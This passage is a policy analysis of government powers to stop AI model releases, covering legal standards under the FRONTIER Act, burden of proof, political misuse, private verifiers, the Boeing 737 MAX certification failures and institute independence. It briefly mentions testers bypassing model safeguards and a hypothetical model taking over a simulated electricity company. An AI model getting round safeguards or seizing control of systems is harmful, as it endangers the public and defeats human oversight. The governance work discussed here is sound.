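How the law defines the grounds for an order can matter more than which official may issue it. In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to sell a new model as a hosted service. With the safeguards off, the model takes over a simulated electricity company in two of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be from 3% to 56%. The institute's testers need 30 hours to get past the safeguards. Nobody knows of a planned attack.

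Suppose the institute's experts think there is a 0.5% chance that the release would lead to a $10 billion catastrophe within a year, though the chance could reasonably be as low as 0.1% or as high as 2%. Multiplying the chance by the damage gives an expected loss of $50 million, with a range from $10 million to $200 million. Suppose also that the model would bring $100 million of benefits in that year beyond what existing models provide.

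| Standard | If the chance is 0.1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Release | Release | Stop |
| The chance must not exceed 0.2% | Release | Stop | Stop |
| Stop only if a catastrophe is close at hand | Release | Release | Release |

The first standard resembles the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk mitigation, which private verification organisations would use to judge the largest developers' safety measures. The standard usefully distinguishes a model that could cure a disease from one that writes slightly better advertisements, but the developer usually knows most about the benefits and has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. If it persuaded officials that the model was worth $1 billion, the standard would allow its release even at a 2% chance of catastrophe. The standard also lets large gains to customers outweigh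 a risk to people who never use the model.

The bill refers to the probability and magnitude of benefits and risks but sets no rule for weighing them. A government that counted catastrophic losses three times as heavily as ordinary gains would, on the central estimate, compare $150 million in weighted losses with $100 million in gains and stop the release. The definition does not clearly rule that out.

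A fixed limit on estimated risk avoids arguments about benefits and treats every developer alike. But officials cannot reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance, even when that difference would decide whether a model can be released. A limit on something testers can measure, such as the hours of expert work needed to break the safeguards, would be easier to apply. It would still need updating, and a developer could meet it without making the model safe in other ways.

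The third standard best protects developers from speculative fears. In its ordinary sense, it would allow an order if intelligence agencies learned that a criminal group was using the model against power companies, but not because the model might one day help such a group. Officials might not get that kind of evidence until it was too late to prevent harm.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of large harm. On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the catastrophe could be years away. A secretary could then argue that a 0.5% chance was a material risk and stop the model in the example at once. A developer would answer that "imminent" must add something, or Congress would not have used the word. The courts might take months to settle the point, so Congress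 should say in the definition how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

Shifting the burden of proof can reverse a result even if the standard stays the same. In the example, nobody can show whether the true chance is nearer 0.1% or 2%. A developer that has to prove the benefits outweigh the risk fails because it cannot rule out the 2%, while a government that has to prove the chance exceeds the fixed limit fails because it cannot rule out the 0.1%. So a law with a strict limit and the burden on the government may stop fewer models than a law with a looser limit and the burden on developers.

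The informal standard in June may have been the strictest. According to an investment column in the Miami Herald, officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to patch every jailbreak before release. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The warning was probably fair, because AISI's experts had bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested. If officials required zero jailbreaks, they would either block every release or enforce the rule only against companies they chose.

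### The cost of each mistake

Officials who wrongly stop a model cause commercial losses and deprive people of a useful tool. A model that is good at finding software flaws also helps defenders repair them. During the June suspension, defenders in allied countries worked without Fable 5, while attackers could use whatever other models they had. Repeated mistakes would also give companies a reason to launch elsewhere or tell officials less.

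Wrongly clearing a model can be worse than needlessly delaying one because some of the consequences are permanent. A company can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did, but this does not undo an attack that has already happened. If the model's weights are open, the company cannot recall the model either. Officials may also face worse personal consequences for this mistake. If a model they cleared helps cause a disaster, everyone will know who cleared it, whereas the people harmed by a needless delay may never learn what they missed. Drug regulators face the same imbalance, which can make an agency too cautious if nobody measures the harm caused by delay.

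A short hold often makes more sense than a final decision. In the example, a six-week delay would cost about $12 million in lost benefits. If further testing had a 50% chance of finding and fixing the weakness that would have led to catastrophe, it would save an expected $25 million at the central estimate of risk, so the hold would be worthwhile even though the benefits standard would not justify a permanent ban. At the low estimate of risk, the hold would save only $5 million, less than it would cost.

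A conditional release can be better than an unrestricted one. Suppose the developer let only verified security teams use the model's hacking abilities, and this cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1% while keeping 80% of the benefits. The expected gain would be $80 million minus $10 million in expected harm, or $70 million, compared with $50 million for an unrestricted release. The model would also meet the fixed limit of 0.2%. The FRONTIER Act allows the secretary to restrict particular users or uses and to tie the restriction to whether certain safeguards are in place. The bill requires the order to describe any repair that would remove the danger, but the secretary can suspend the model even if a repair is available. A law should also require the official to explain in writing, before imposing a complete ban, why conditions would not be enough.

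By the same calculation, the case for waiting should be stronger for open weights. But the emergency power helps only if officials know about the release in time, and the FRONTIER Act lets a developer publish its report on the same day as the weights.

### Political misuse and false reassurance

An official who can switch off a company's main product could use the threat of an order to punish a critic, help a rival or win an unrelated concession. Zafar notes that the restrictions on Fable and Mythos followed the Pentagon's decision to flag Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The jailbreak is a plausible innocent explanation for the directive, and the timing alone does not show retaliation. But the government gave no reasons, so the suspicion cannot be dispelled.

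The FRONTIER Act would reduce this danger in several ways. The secretary would have to send Congress every order and its basis within three days, and report twice a year on how the department had used the power. Final orders would be public, and the secretary would have to explain any redactions. If the department had already published relevant test methods, it would have to apply them before making its findings, so it could not easily invent a special test for a company it disliked. Because orders would expire, an official would have to sign a fresh justification every 90 days to keep a ban in place.

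The bill still concentrates authority in one political appointee. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security but can overrule that official, whom the secretary also appoints. Congress could require the government's testing institute to give its own written opinion on each order, and require the secretary to publish any disagreement with that opinion, while leaving the secretary free to act against it. The secretary should also have to publish provisional orders, which the bill does not require even though they could keep a model off the market for 45 days.

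Officials can also misuse the power by failing to use it. A government might ignore alarming test results for a model made by a company that supported it or that it regarded as a national champion. Expiry dates and appeals do not help here, since they protect only the company that receives an order. The bill's emergency procedure does not require the secretary to explain a decision not to act. A legislature could require the government to answer in writing within a few days whenever the institute recommends a restriction, and to send a copy to the committee that oversees the institute. In a parliamentary system like Britain's, the committee could then question the minister before the release went ahead.

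The power to block a release may also make the public too confident. While testing is only advisory, people can see that officials have not approved anything. If a government can block a model but doesn't, many people will assume that the model is safe. Anthropic's June statement defending Fable 5 shows how easily a company can encourage this assumption. It cited pre-launch testing in which the US government and AISI attacked the model's safeguards. That was relevant evidence, but the institutes had not certified the model.

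If officials let a release proceed, they should state in the public notice only that they found no legal grounds to stop it. A hospital deciding whether to use a model learns very little from a finding that it poses no imminent catastrophic risk.

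## Who should do the testing?

A government that makes testing compulsory could have one institute both test models and decide what to do about the results, or have the institute report to a separate regulator. It could also license private firms to check developers, or let developers test their own models while officials check the work. The table gives a rough judgement of each arrangement, assuming the government funds it properly.

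| | Institute tests and decides | Institute tests, regulator decides | Licensed private verifiers | Company tests, government checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | All in one team | Both bodies need experts | Can pay market salaries | Knows the model best |
| Speed | No handover, but formal procedures burden the testers | Handover takes time | Fast if there are enough verifiers | Fastest |
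| Independence | Strong towards companies, weaker towards ministers | Testers have no stake in the decision | Strong towards ministers, weaker towards the companies that pay | Weakest |
| Access to secrets | Good | Good, if both have cleared staff | Good for company secrets, slow for state secrets | Complete for company secrets, poor for state secrets |
| Accountability | One body to blame, but it judges its own tests | Clear, if both publish their reasons | Mostly through the licence | Weak unless officials can spot mistakes |

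### One body or two?

British politicians mostly want to keep testing apart from enforcement. In April, a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described AISI's role as building evidence to inform government decisions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November that research institutions should inform decisions about acceptable risk, but that these decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Under this division, AISI would supply the evidence and another authority would use the power to halt a release. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain. The committee complains in its own report that many regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates them.

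The main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that people talk less freely to an organisation that can punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended making AISI an independent technical body by statute, but warned that turning it into a regulator would threaten its position as a trusted adviser. Industry took part in the discussions behind that paper, and companies naturally prefer a tester without enforcement powers.

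Aviation provides better evidence. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes and near misses. Many did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so within a year NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before passing on what it learns, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. The scheme has since collected more than two million reports.

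An AI law could copy this arrangement. The institute would send the regulator its test results and any evidence of serious danger, but could keep an engineer's tentative worries to itself while it investigated them. Without a rule like this, separating the institute from the regulator would do little to encourage engineers to speak candidly.

The main objection to separation is that a regulator without its own experts depends on somebody else's judgement. Suppose the institute reports that its testers needed 30 hours to break a model's safeguards. The regulator has to decide whether 30 hours is enough, and the developer will send specialists to argue that it is. Officials who cannot follow the argument will either accept the institute's recommendation or give way to the developer. If they always follow the institute, the institute is making the decisions without having to answer for them.

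The regulator therefore needs a small technical staff of its own. Fifteen experts would cost about $5 million a year at IFP's rates, which is cheap compared with the testing. The two bodies could exchange staff, although too much exchange would undo the separation. The EU houses both testers and enforcers in its AI Office. This avoids the handover, but a company helping with an evaluation is then talking to the office that may later seek to fine it.

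For Britain, separating testing from enforcement looks better. AISI still depends on cooperation from foreign companies that it could hardly compel, so it has more to lose from becoming an enforcer than an American institute would.

### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would give much of the work to private firms called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which developers in its highest tier would have to hire. The IVOs would also check models in internal use.

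Under the US House bill, an organisation must apply to the Commerce Department for a licence to become an IVO. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods, staff and subcontractors, and how it will keep its tests up to date. The department must revoke the licence if the IVO departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence or uses obsolete methods. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

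Once hired, the IVO can demand unredacted records and access to systems and staff. Its reports go to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before the department sees them. The deadlines are short.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| IVO reports on the developer's safety measures | At least every six months |
| Developer describes what it will do about any problems | 14 days after receiving the report |
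| IVO gives its opinion of that response | 7 days later |
| Developer sends the department its own report and publishes a redacted version of the IVO's | 30 days after receiving the IVO's report |
| IVO corrects an earlier finding that no longer holds | 7 days after it reaches that conclusion |
| IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary of commerce | 72 hours after it reaches that conclusion |

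The 72-hour period starts only when the IVO has concluded that the danger is imminent, which could take weeks of testing. The secretary then decides whether to use the bill's emergency powers. For lesser problems, the IVO recommends repairs. The bill itself sets no fine for developers that reject a recommendation, but the department must write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory.

IVOs would also take a while to appear. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers would have up to a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the first licence came six months after the rules, the duty to hire one might not take full effect until early 2029. The duty would never take effect if no suitable firm applied for a licence.

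In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) sets out the supporters' case. Private firms could provide oversight without sacrificing the speed of a commercial industry, whereas a government agency can take years to act. The firms would also stand between the developers and the White House. Pay is also a strong argument for private firms. According to the FAS proposal for a national laboratory, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on most federal salaries, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. An IVO could in theory match those salaries, and competition might reward whichever firm developed better tests.

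Sexton's criticisms are more persuasive than the case for speed. Developers would pay the IVOs that audit them, which could lead the IVOs to approve models without real scrutiny. The secretary of commerce would still make the decisions, so IVOs would provide less protection from politics than their supporters hope. Private firms would also find it harder to get classified information, but this seems manageable because many American contractors already hold security clearances, and CAISI could run the few tests that need the most secret material.

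Sexton's most important criticism is that the bill never requires anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. An IVO that reports every six months could publish a favourable report in January and not examine a model released in February until the summer. Congress could require an IVO's opinion before each release, but the developer would then be paying for an opinion it needed urgently and wanted to be favourable.

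### Who pays the verifier

If six developers met the threshold and three IVOs shared them equally, each IVO would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. The bill requires the department to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing where an IVO's money comes from. For the simpler yearly audit of large developers, the bill forbids fees that depend on the result, but it has no such clause for IVOs. It also does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one.

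An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The share of readings falsely reported as within the limit fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less, according to results published in 2013. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging the safety of an AI model, so repeat measurements would be less decisive for IVOs. But Congress could copy the other two changes fairly easily, by charging developers to finance a central fund and letting the Commerce Department choose their verifiers.

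The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take the job, because one lawsuit could bankrupt a small firm. But a careless IVO would risk only its licence. If there were only two or three IVOs, the department might hesitate to revoke a licence, because the firm's clients would have few alternatives.

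Congress's auditors would have to report every year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. The reports would reveal any shortage, but Congress would have to fix it.

### What happened when Boeing certified its own aircraft

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work on its behalf. For a long time the FAA chose many of these employees itself, and they reported to FAA staff. From 2009, under a new system, Boeing selected and managed its own. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually did this work, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

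Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

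The FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 later. In October 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate.

The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, was harsher. It found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but nobody told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

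Some inquiries condemned delegation, but a committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was generally sound, though it recommended improvements. Delegation had coincided with many years of very safe flying, and the FAA would have needed thousands more staff to do without it.

In December 2020 Congress kept the system but changed it. The FAA now has to approve each company representative, and representatives can contact its staff directly. Companies that pressure representatives face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA more about critical systems, and the agency has to review new safety-critical features before it can delegate work on them. In November 2019 the FAA had also taken back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX, and it returned part of that job to Boeing only in September 2025. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing could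 still retaliate against representatives because it controlled their pay and layoff rankings.

### How far the comparison holds

Like Boeing, an AI developer knows its product far better than the officials who check it. Late changes are dangerous in both industries, as the improvement between two versions of Mythos Preview showed. An engineer at an AI company who found an alarming result days before a launch might face the same pressure as Boeing's representatives did.

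Delegating testing to the developer is in some respects riskier for AI than for aircraft. The FAA had detailed standards to check Boeing's work against, and Boeing could not sell the aircraft without the agency's approval. No comparable standard exists for loss of control, and American developers don't need approval to release a model. Certifying the 737 MAX took about five years, while AI companies release new models every few months, so officials have much less time to notice a mistake. A crash is also obvious, whereas a model might help a criminal without anyone learning of it.

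On the other hand, outsiders can test an AI model much more cheaply than an aircraft. An institute with access can repeat a developer's test the same afternoon and run it a thousand times. Suppose officials repeated a random 10% of the tests a company reported. If the company had falsified one test, they would have a 10% chance of repeating it. If it had falsified 20, they would have an 88% chance of repeating at least one. Repeating tests would not reveal a danger that the company had honestly failed to look for.

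The institute could let companies run routine tests with agreed methods, such as rerunning an automated benchmark after an update. It should test new abilities and the safeguards against the worst harms itself. If it delegated those tests too, it would soon have nobody who could tell when a company was wrong, which is roughly what happened when the US aviation regulator left much of the safety review of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, to Boeing.

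### Protection from companies and ministers

An industry has captured a public body when the body puts the industry's interests before the public's. This can happen without bribery, since officials may spend their days with company engineers, hope to join them one day and come to share their view of what is reasonable. Ministers can also put pressure on an institute, for instance by asking it to delay an unfavorable finding until after a trade deal.

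A director who can lose the job over an unwelcome report has a reason to soften it. To prevent this, the chair of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which assesses the government's spending plans, serves a five-year term, and the chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss the chair without the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee. The director of an AI institute could have the same protections, with consent required from the committee that oversees the institute. The United States has less freedom to do this. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, and a powerful AI agency with one director might face the same objection.

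**Conflict rules.** Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs ARIA, a public body that funds research. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair. Chi Onwurah of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her 4 September letter to Narayan, and asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping out of particular decisions. Some surely are for an institute that tests only a handful of companies, because a director who had to stay out of every decision about Anthropic would miss a large part of the job. The law should therefore bar anyone who works for a frontier developer from leading or governing the institute.

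A long ban on testers leaving to join a developer would protect the institute's judgement but put off many of the engineers it needs. It would be fairer to pay testers while they wait to take such jobs. If 20 senior testers on £145,000 a year left AISI each year, paying each of them for six months would cost £1.45 million, or about 2.4% of its annual budget. Recruits from companies should stay off tests of their former employer's models for a year or two.

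Multi-year public funding, with compulsory fees covering part of the cost, also makes it harder for a minister to retaliate for a finding by cutting the institute's budget the next year.

The institute should have the right to publish its general assessments of risk as well as its test results. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham chose to publish AISI's November letter, which supported the announcement he was making that day. A prime minister who found such a warning inconvenient might have withheld it.

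An independent institute must still answer to the legislature. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director in September that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested to gather evidence for an inquiry. A statute could require the director to appear before the committee within, say, 14 days of a request.

The Fable 5 episode shows another way politics can influence decisions about models. According to Sexton, the June directive followed a tip from another company to officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. A rival's tip may well be correct, but the government should have the institute test the claim before acting on it, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

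### Agency, statutory body or national laboratory

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal identity of its own. When it published its letter to Burnham in late November, its website described it as "a research organisation within the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology", which the government had disbanded months earlier. CAISI is similarly a unit of NIST. A permanent institute could take one of the three forms in the table.

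| Legal form | Main advantage | Main weakness | Could it hold powers over companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency inside a department | Quick to set up and close to secret information | Ministers can redirect, merge or close it | Yes, usually in the minister's name |
| Independent statutory body | Only the legislature can change its purpose | Takes time to legislate, and may drift from what ministers need | Yes, in its own name |
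| National laboratory run by a contractor | Free to hire and pay outside civil service rules | Depends on its contract and on a sponsor able to supervise it | No, it can only test and advise |

The Tony Blair Institute warns about the first form. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was meant to become independent, but the government never made it so, and the institute's paper concludes that this made the centre less effective. The paper suggests the National Data Guardian as a model for AISI. The guardian is an official who issues guidance on health data and is independent of the health department by law. Enforcement powers belong to the data protection regulator, not the guardian, so this model also separates advice from enforcement.

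The third form is common in American science. Caltech, for example, manages NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which has landed several rovers on Mars. The FAS proposal follows this model. Its guide for the full-scale version is another such laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year. In the most successful cases, the sponsor sets the goals and the laboratory chooses the methods.

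FAS also describes some problems. Recent laboratories took 12 to 18 months to set up after the government announced its plans, and some have drifted into work outside their original mission. When the Department of Energy tightened its supervision of its laboratories, critics complained of micromanagement. A laboratory also cannot make decisions that US rules reserve for government employees, such as ordering a company to stop a release, so it would be suitable only if somebody else made those decisions.

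There is a good case for that division of labour in the United States. A laboratory could pay the testers properly, while a smaller CAISI supervised the contract, ran the classified work and advised the secretary of commerce. Britain has less need for a contractor because AISI already has special arrangements for pay and hiring, which a statute could protect.
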